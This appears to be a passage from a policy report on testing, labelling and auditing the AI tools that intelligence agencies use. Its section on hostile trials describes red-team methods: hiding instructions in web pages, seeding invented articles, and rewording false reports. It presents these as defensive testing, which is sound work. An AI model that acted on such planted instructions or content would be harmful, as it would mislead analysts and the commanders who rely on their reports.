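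| Evidence | Preparing to attack | Autumn exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospital | Consistent | Consistent |
| Troops moved close to the border | Consistent | Consistent |
| Same brigades trained there in past autumns | Consistent | Consistent |
| Conscripts expect to be home by the 20th | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Three of the four rows fit both explanations, so they barely help analysts choose between them. Only the conscripts' messages count against an attack, and the grid shows how much depends on whether their officers told them the truth.

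The technique has done poorly in controlled tests. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known answer. The analysts trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who didn't use the technique were slightly more accurate than those who did, although its users were better at assessing which information was useful.

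Simple arithmetic helped far more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. The average error fell by 61%. Software could do both steps with very little effort on any screen where analysts enter their own estimates. But the averaging works only if the analysts have not all copied the machine's number.

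Structured work in groups has better results. In 2017, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme to combine crowdsourcing with structured techniques (Edwards, 2017, *IARPA Program Seeks to Build Up Analytic Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing-Based Platforms*). *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) reports on an ODNI-sponsored study in which groups of professional analysts drafted reports on an online platform using a technique called Contending Analyses. Their reports were better reasoned than those the analysts produced with their usual tools by 1.37 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen report from the platform would be better reasoned than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time.

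That is a large effect, but the study changed the group, the platform and the technique at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. It also scored reasoning rather than accuracy, and a well-reasoned report on Iraq in 2002 could still have concluded that the weapons probably existed.

REASON is IARPA's current attempt to support analysts' reasoning with AI. IARPA's *REASON* describes software that works like a grammar checker for evidence and argument. The analyst writes the report herself. Given her draft, the software suggests evidence she has not considered, including contrary evidence, and indicates which alternative explanations have the strongest support. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites Curveball as the sort of failure REASON should help prevent, and describes a plan for nearly four years of development with testing by an independent team.

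IARPA's published material on REASON so far describes the aims and the testing plan but reports no findings. The design is promising because the analyst commits to an argument before the tool comments on it, so she reads the comments as objections rather than as a first draft. In 2023 the programme manager thought it had a very good chance of success, while IARPA noted that success was not guaranteed.

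Automatic critics can miss bad reasoning in well-written reports. *DREAM* (2026) planted flaws such as circular arguments in otherwise fluent reports. An existing critic lowered its scores by only about 9% on average, and sometimes rated the flawed report above the sound one. A critic built to probe the reasoning lowered its scores by about 40%. An agency that buys a critic could test it by planting similar flaws in its own old reports.

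Analysts will also learn to dismiss all of a critic's objections if it raises ten on every draft and nine are trivial. Asking the critic for the one piece of evidence that would most change the conclusion might work better than asking it for every weakness.

### Comparing several models

Another design puts the same question to models from different companies and highlights where their answers differ, to catch errors that only one model makes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations and found that references given by three or more models were correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the others.

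The value of agreement between models depends on the kind of error. Models rarely make up the same reference, so agreement is good evidence that a reference exists. But if three models read the same planted article about ferry repairs, they can all repeat it accurately, and their agreement is no evidence that the ferries need repairing. Agreement is therefore worth more when the models have searched different collections, while disagreement is always a reason to open the sources. Running three models adds only a modest cost, but someone has to read the differences, which will be in wording far more often than in substance.

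### What checking costs

Suppose a summary has 60 claims and 3 of them are wrong. The analyst has time to check 20, picks them at random, and always recognizes an error when she looks at the source. The chance that she misses all three errors is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58), or about 29%, so she has a 71% chance of finding at least one. The chance that she finds all three is (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58), or about 3%. If each check takes two minutes, the other possibilities are:

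| Claims checked | Time | Finds at least one error | Finds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 43% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 71% | 3% |
| 30 | 1 hour | 88% | 12% |
| 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 97% | 29% |
| 60 | 2 hours | 100% | 100% |

Checking a sample of claims is a good way to learn that a summary has errors, but it often doesn't find all of them. If a 60-claim summary has three errors, an analyst who checks 40 claims at random will miss at least one error 71% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding all three, she would have to check 59 claims. A sensible rule would be to reject the summary or check all of it if the sample contains an error, rather than correct only that sentence.

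The analyst can do better by choosing which claims to check. If the main conclusion depends on six of them, checking those six takes 12 minutes and protects the conclusion from errors in them. An automatic checker could also help her choose. If it flagged 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, it would flag about eight of the 60 claims, including an average of 2.4 of the three wrong ones. Checking eight claims at random would find an average of 0.4.

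People often object that checking every claim cancels the time the tool saves, and for short material they are right. If the 60 claims summarize 40 cables that take three minutes each to read, the analyst could read every cable in two hours. Reading the summary would take ten minutes and checking every claim another two hours, and she would still not know what the summary left out.

The objection is weaker for large collections, because checking time depends on the length of the summary and reading time depends on the length of the sources. If the same 60 claims summarize 400 reports, reading all the reports would take 20 hours, and full checking still takes 2 hours 10 minutes. That saving of nearly 18 hours applies to questions like "What do these reports say about the ferries?" but not to questions like "Is there a warning in here that we have missed?", because checking the claims in a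 summary can't find a report that the summary left out.

The tool also still saves time when it only points the analyst to documents she then reads herself, since a bad pointer wastes only a few minutes. The same is true for background material where a wrong date does little harm, and for foreign-language posts that nobody would otherwise have opened, though checking those requires someone who reads the language. The tool saves little time on a cable from a well-placed agent, because the cable is short and the exact wording of its doubts is often the most valuable part.

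These times are invented, and agencies would need to measure their own. Palmieri and colleagues found that studies of AI for open-source intelligence cover collection and analysis well but neglect verification, so those studies are of little help with the estimate.

The time saved hardly matters when deciding whether to use force. The report on the Chinese ship may have contained dozens of statements, but only the claim about nuclear components could justify boarding it, so that was the claim to check.

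## How should agencies test, label and audit these tools?

An analyst who checks every important claim still cannot find out how often her tool drops a caveat, which reports it never shows her, or whether last week's update made it worse. Only the agency can arrange what is needed to answer those questions: hundreds of cases, records from many desks, and deliberately deceptive tests.

### Replaying old crises

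An agency can load the reports it held before a past event, ask the tool for a summary and a probability, and compare the answers with what happened. For the 1973 war, testers would load every report Israel had received by 5 October.

Famous wars make poor tests because the model learned how they ended during training. Changing the names in a file on the 1973 Yom Kippur War helps little, because the canal, the huge military exercise and the evacuation of Soviet families still identify the war. Agencies can test on crises in their archives that never became public, which public researchers can't do. They can also use events that happened after the model's training ended, though some of these become unusable with each new model because its training data is more recent.

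The test should also include crises that did not end in an attack. Suppose an agency picks 40 old cases, 10 of which ended in an attack. A tool that always predicts an attack would be wrong in 30 of them, but it would get a perfect score if the test included only the 10 attacks. The test should therefore include both Israel's false alarm in the spring of 1973 and the October war.

Agencies can use old files to test summaries as well as forecasts. Testers could take Curveball's reports, list in advance the ten details a summary needs, such as the fact that American officers could not question him, and count how many the tool includes. They should do the same for sources who turned out to be truthful, because otherwise a tool could score well by casting doubt on everybody.

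### Scoring the forecasts

Testers can also use the Brier score, which Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian analysts' forecasts, to compare tools that state probabilities. A forecast of *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and testers average the scores over many forecasts.

In the earlier example, the chance of an attack was 83% if the five warnings were independent and 6% if they all copied one source. Suppose they were copies, and only one of two tools detected the copying. If no attack follows, the tool that gave 83% scores about 0.69, and the tool that gave 6% scores about 0.003.

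| Forecast | Score if no attack follows | Score if an attack follows | Average over 100 such cases, 6 of which end in attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 6% | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.056 |

An agency that judges its software only on the last crisis could easily keep the worse tool. In the six cases that end in attack, the tool that counted one source five times looks far better than the one that detected the copying.

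The score also makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are. If attacks come in 2% of months, a program that prints "2%" every month averages about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the forecast never shows which months are riskier. Testers should check whether a tool scores better than that program on the same questions. They shouldn't use the Canadian analysts' average of 0.074 as a pass mark, because those analysts answered different questions.

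### The reports nobody reads

Triage errors are harder to score than forecasts because the missed reports go unread. The obvious check is to read some of the rejected reports. In the earlier example, software flagged about 1,009 of 100,000 items a day and set aside about 99,000. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the rejected items, chosen at random, and find that none of them matters.

That result is weaker than it sounds. If 1% of the rejected items mattered, a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At the usual 95% confidence level, the sample therefore rules out only rates above 1%, or 990 of the 99,000 rejected items. The whole stream in that example held ten important items a day, so the sample is almost no help in judging whether the software missed any of them.

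Reading more items doesn't solve the problem. To be 95% sure that the pile held fewer than ten important items, reviewers would have to read about 26,000 items from it and find none that were important, which would take 53 people a full day at one item a minute. Reading 300 a day for a year and finding nothing would lower the upper limit to about three missed items a day, but only if the software, the sources and the adversary's behaviour stayed much the same all year.

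Checking a random sample of rejected items is still an easy way to detect gross failures. If the software had stopped reading one language properly and 5% of the rejected items mattered as a result, a sample of 300 would almost certainly reveal the problem.

### Planting reports and errors

Real warnings are too rare for an agency to measure what share the software catches, so the agency has to create its own. Staff write realistic reports that any competent analyst would want to see, mix them in with the incoming reports, and count how many the software flags. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

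The mix of planted items matters more than the total. Suppose testers plant 60, of which 40 resemble past threats and 20 describe something new, such as an invasion fleet made up of ferries. If the software flags 38 of the familiar items and 8 of the new ones, its overall catch rate is 77%, but it catches 95% of the familiar items and only 40% of the new ones. The 40% figure is rough, since with 20 items the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but it would be enough to stop an agency relying on the software to detect new kinds of threat. The people who write the items also share the agency's assumptions, so they may leave out threats it doesn't expect. American officers writing test items in 1941 would have planted reports of an attack on the Philippines, where they expected Japan to strike, rather than on Pearl Harbor.

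Planted errors can test analysts too, and they give analysts a reason to keep looking. The analyst in the earlier example reviews 40 sentences a day, which contain about four errors in a month of 20 working days, too few to show how well she catches them. If the agency adds one planted error a day and she catches 14 of the 20, her catch rate is about 70%. If she also caught three real errors that month, there were probably about four real errors in total, provided the planted ones were about as hard to spot.

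False reports planted to test a warning system are dangerous if people take them for real ones. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario somehow reached the live displays of the US air defence command, which showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error by checking the radars and satellites. Planted reports should therefore carry a hidden mark that keeps them out of any finished product, and the software should tell analysts that a report was planted as soon as they accept or reject it.

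### Hostile trials and updates

Agencies can test a copy of the system with an adversary's methods. A test team hides instructions in web pages, fills an obscure topic with invented articles, rewords one false report 400 times, and counts how many summaries change. The team must be free to adjust its attacks after each failure, because defences that stopped every fixed attack have failed against attackers who adapted.

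A test in which every planted page fails does not rule out successful attacks, just as a sample of rejected items with no errors does not rule out errors in the rest. If 50 planted pages all fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%. Even a success rate of 1% would give an adversary with 200 independent attempts an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

A new model, an edited instruction, a different threshold or another translation program can each change what analysts see and make these results out of date, so each should trigger a retest. As with a change of rating scale, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand stored items. Someone should then read the items on which the two versions disagree, because the average can stay the same even when many labels change. The agency has to keep the stored items secret from the supplier, or the next model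 may have been trained on them.

### Logs and near misses

When an error gets through, agencies need to be able to trace where it entered. A useful log keeps the analyst's question, the instructions added to it, the exact model version, copies of the documents retrieved, the output, every later edit, and the names of the people who approved and received the product. Keeping the output is essential because the same model can answer the same question differently an hour later.

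With such a log, investigators of the false report on the Chinese ship could have seen what kind of error the chatbot had made. Logs can also help agencies find the assessments affected by a bad source. In 2002 the Pentagon issued a notice that one Iraqi source was a fabricator, but the notice was never linked to his report. A log linking each product to its sources could have produced a list of every assessment that needed correcting.

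Logging analysts' queries creates a security risk, because a full record of them shows what the government doesn't know. A foreign intelligence service would want that record more than most of the answers to those queries. The agency has to guard it as closely as its best sources and limit who can search it.

Near misses let an agency learn about errors before they cause harm, but only if people report them. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. An analyst who expects to be punished for trusting a chatbot is likely to fix the draft and tell nobody. The agency should also trace a random sample of finished intelligence reports back to their sources, including only reports that nobody has complained about, because the errors it already knows about are mostly the obvious ones.

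### What the law requires

US law covers some of this. The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the defence act for the same fiscal year. It extended the agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they use for intelligence work, called for common testing standards, and ordered the agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their systems.

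The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would write the standards of Intelligence Community Directive 203 into law in its section 603. The standards are currently set by directive, which a future director could rewrite. Most all-source products would need a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, and any change from earlier judgements. Agencies would also have to develop metrics for how well their analysts follow the standards.

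The bill exempts products of fewer than 300 words and everything written for the President's Daily Brief from that extra section, though not from the standards themselves. The exemption is understandable because the explanation could be longer than the article, but it covers the products in which the Iraq commission found the most alarming headlines and the least room for doubt, and in which a machine summary has to leave out the most. Section 603 also does not expressly require anyone to compare forecasts with outcomes, so an agency could comply without ever calculating a Brier score.

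Section 702 concerns intelligence that informs lethal strikes. The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days to review the policies on AI in this work and 90 days to review every workflow that uses it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, would study how leading models could cause errors, at what point those errors arise, and how to catch them. The director would have to report to Congress on whether a person must review AI output before it goes out, and whether users know when a tool's training data ends and which databases it cannot reach.

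Under section 703, the agencies would examine whether to identify information that AI has generated or materially changed, and how to keep it identified as it moves. The chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies would work with each agency's AI chief to set up a process for reviewing the tests and benchmarks that each agency uses. Section 707 would have IARPA study how the agencies' AI could contribute to unintended escalation. Its scenarios include judgements that neglect alternative explanations and uses of AI too rushed for independent verification, which fits the ship incident well. IARPA could take 90 days to start and would have to brief Congress within 180 days of the act, so it might have only about three months for the research.

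| Check | What S. 4615 would do about it |
|---|---|
| Tests on past crises | Review each agency's testing methods, without prescribing any |
| Planted items and samples of rejected reports | Nothing specific |
| Hostile trials | Fund research by IARPA, including controlled demonstrations |
| Retests after an update | Keep benchmarks in step with the systems' capabilities |
| Logs | Have the director consider logging rules for AI agents that act on their own |
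| Near-miss review | Track security compromises of AI systems |
| Labels | Require them on output that could inform lethal targeting |

Two of these rows are narrow in scope. The bill's definition of an AI agent excludes systems that only give a person information or advice, so its logging rules would not cover an ordinary summarizer. Its incident process covers compromises to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Planted text might count as such a compromise, but a chatbot misidentifying cargo without outside interference probably would not.

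The House committee's version would "significantly" increase funding for access to the most advanced models and require an evaluation of how AI could help manage open-source collection, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. It would also write the position of chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies into law. The Biden administration had appointed one, but it is unclear whether anyone does the job now. This matters because the Senate bill assigns much of its work on testing and labels to that officer.

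By early December 2026 neither version had become law. In August the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still listed the bill on the Senate's calendar. Congress attached the intelligence acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 to the annual defence acts and may do so again, but this year's defence bill has been contested. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that it cleared the House by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war with Iran. On 4 December *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the final package could appear within days. Negotiators may still change or drop the AI sections, as last year's final act left out the House's open-source reforms.

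Britain relies much more on secrecy and closed-door oversight. Its intelligence agencies fall outside the Freedom of Information Act, and ministers can certify that national security exempts the agencies' data from parts of data protection law. This is partly why Privacy International had to fill so many gaps with assumptions. The agencies may still test their tools, and GCHQ may well test more carefully than anyone, but outsiders have no way to tell.

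### The case for moving quickly

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Under the strategy, a main criterion for buying models is whether the supplier can deliver new ones within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive requirements that no statute imposes, so it could waive a testing rule that exists only in Pentagon policy but not one set by an act of Congress.

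Delaying a new tool for testing also causes harm. Suppose an agency's current tool gets 2% of claims wrong, its replacement gets 1% wrong, and analysts read 10,000 claims a month. Keeping the current tool through three months of testing would expose them to 300 extra errors. A longer delay leaves more foreign-language posts unread while rival intelligence services adopt their own tools. Officials who make this argument are right that the old system never went through the tests they are now asked to run on the new one.

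The argument is strongest when the replacement is better, which nobody knows without testing it. A model that halves the rate of wrong dates could also drop twice as many caveats. Much of the conflict disappears if the agency prepares its stored items, planted reports and scoring rules before a new model arrives. Software can run a few thousand items overnight, and people then need to read only the disagreements, which should fit into 30 days. In the meantime, analysts could use the new model to find documents to read themselves, while anything that might justify force stays on the tested version.

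### Do labels work?

Readers generally can't recognize machine-edited text, so someone has to tell them. Section 706 of the Senate bill would require a label on AI output used to develop intelligence that could reasonably help in lethal targeting. The label would name the AI system, describe the task it performed and give a contact who can answer questions. It would have to stay prominent for anyone who later handles the material on an intelligence agency's system.

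That design is good but narrow. A report about a ship's cargo supported a boarding, which is not obviously lethal targeting. The analyst worked for a military headquarters that may not count as an intelligence agency, and the commanders who read the report may have used other systems.

A label is informative only if some reports lack it. Suppose 3% of reports written with AI contain a serious error, compared with 1% of the rest. If a tenth of all reports use AI, the average error rate is 1.2%, and a reader who sees the label should raise her estimate of the chance of a serious error from 1.2% to 3%. If 95% of reports use AI, the average is already 2.9%, and the label raises her estimate by only 0.1 percentage points. The CIA plans to put AI in all its analytic platforms, so the future will look more like the second case. Labels will also spread if they follow every piece of text, since one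 machine-translated post would be enough to mark a brief built from 40 reports.

A label that describes the task the AI performed stays useful after readers have stopped noticing "AI was used", because it points them to something they can do.

| Label on the ferry report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| AI was used | Very little |
| A model translated the post, and no linguist has checked it | Ask a linguist about the verb |
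| A model inferred the military purpose, and no analyst has read the post | Hold the decision until someone has |
| A model corrected the spelling | Ignore it |

The bill requires disclosure of the task but not of what a person has checked, which is what a commander most needs to know. If this were added, an analyst in a hurry could tick "checked" without opening the source. The log can expose this by recording whether she opened it.

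Reassuring labels could instead make readers trust a tool too much. The West Point cadets followed the advice more readily when the system was described as having had "extensive testing and training", and "Approved system" on every page could have a similar effect. A figure from the agency's own trials, such as "in planted tests this tool missed 12 of 20 unfamiliar warnings", would be harder to mistake for a guarantee.
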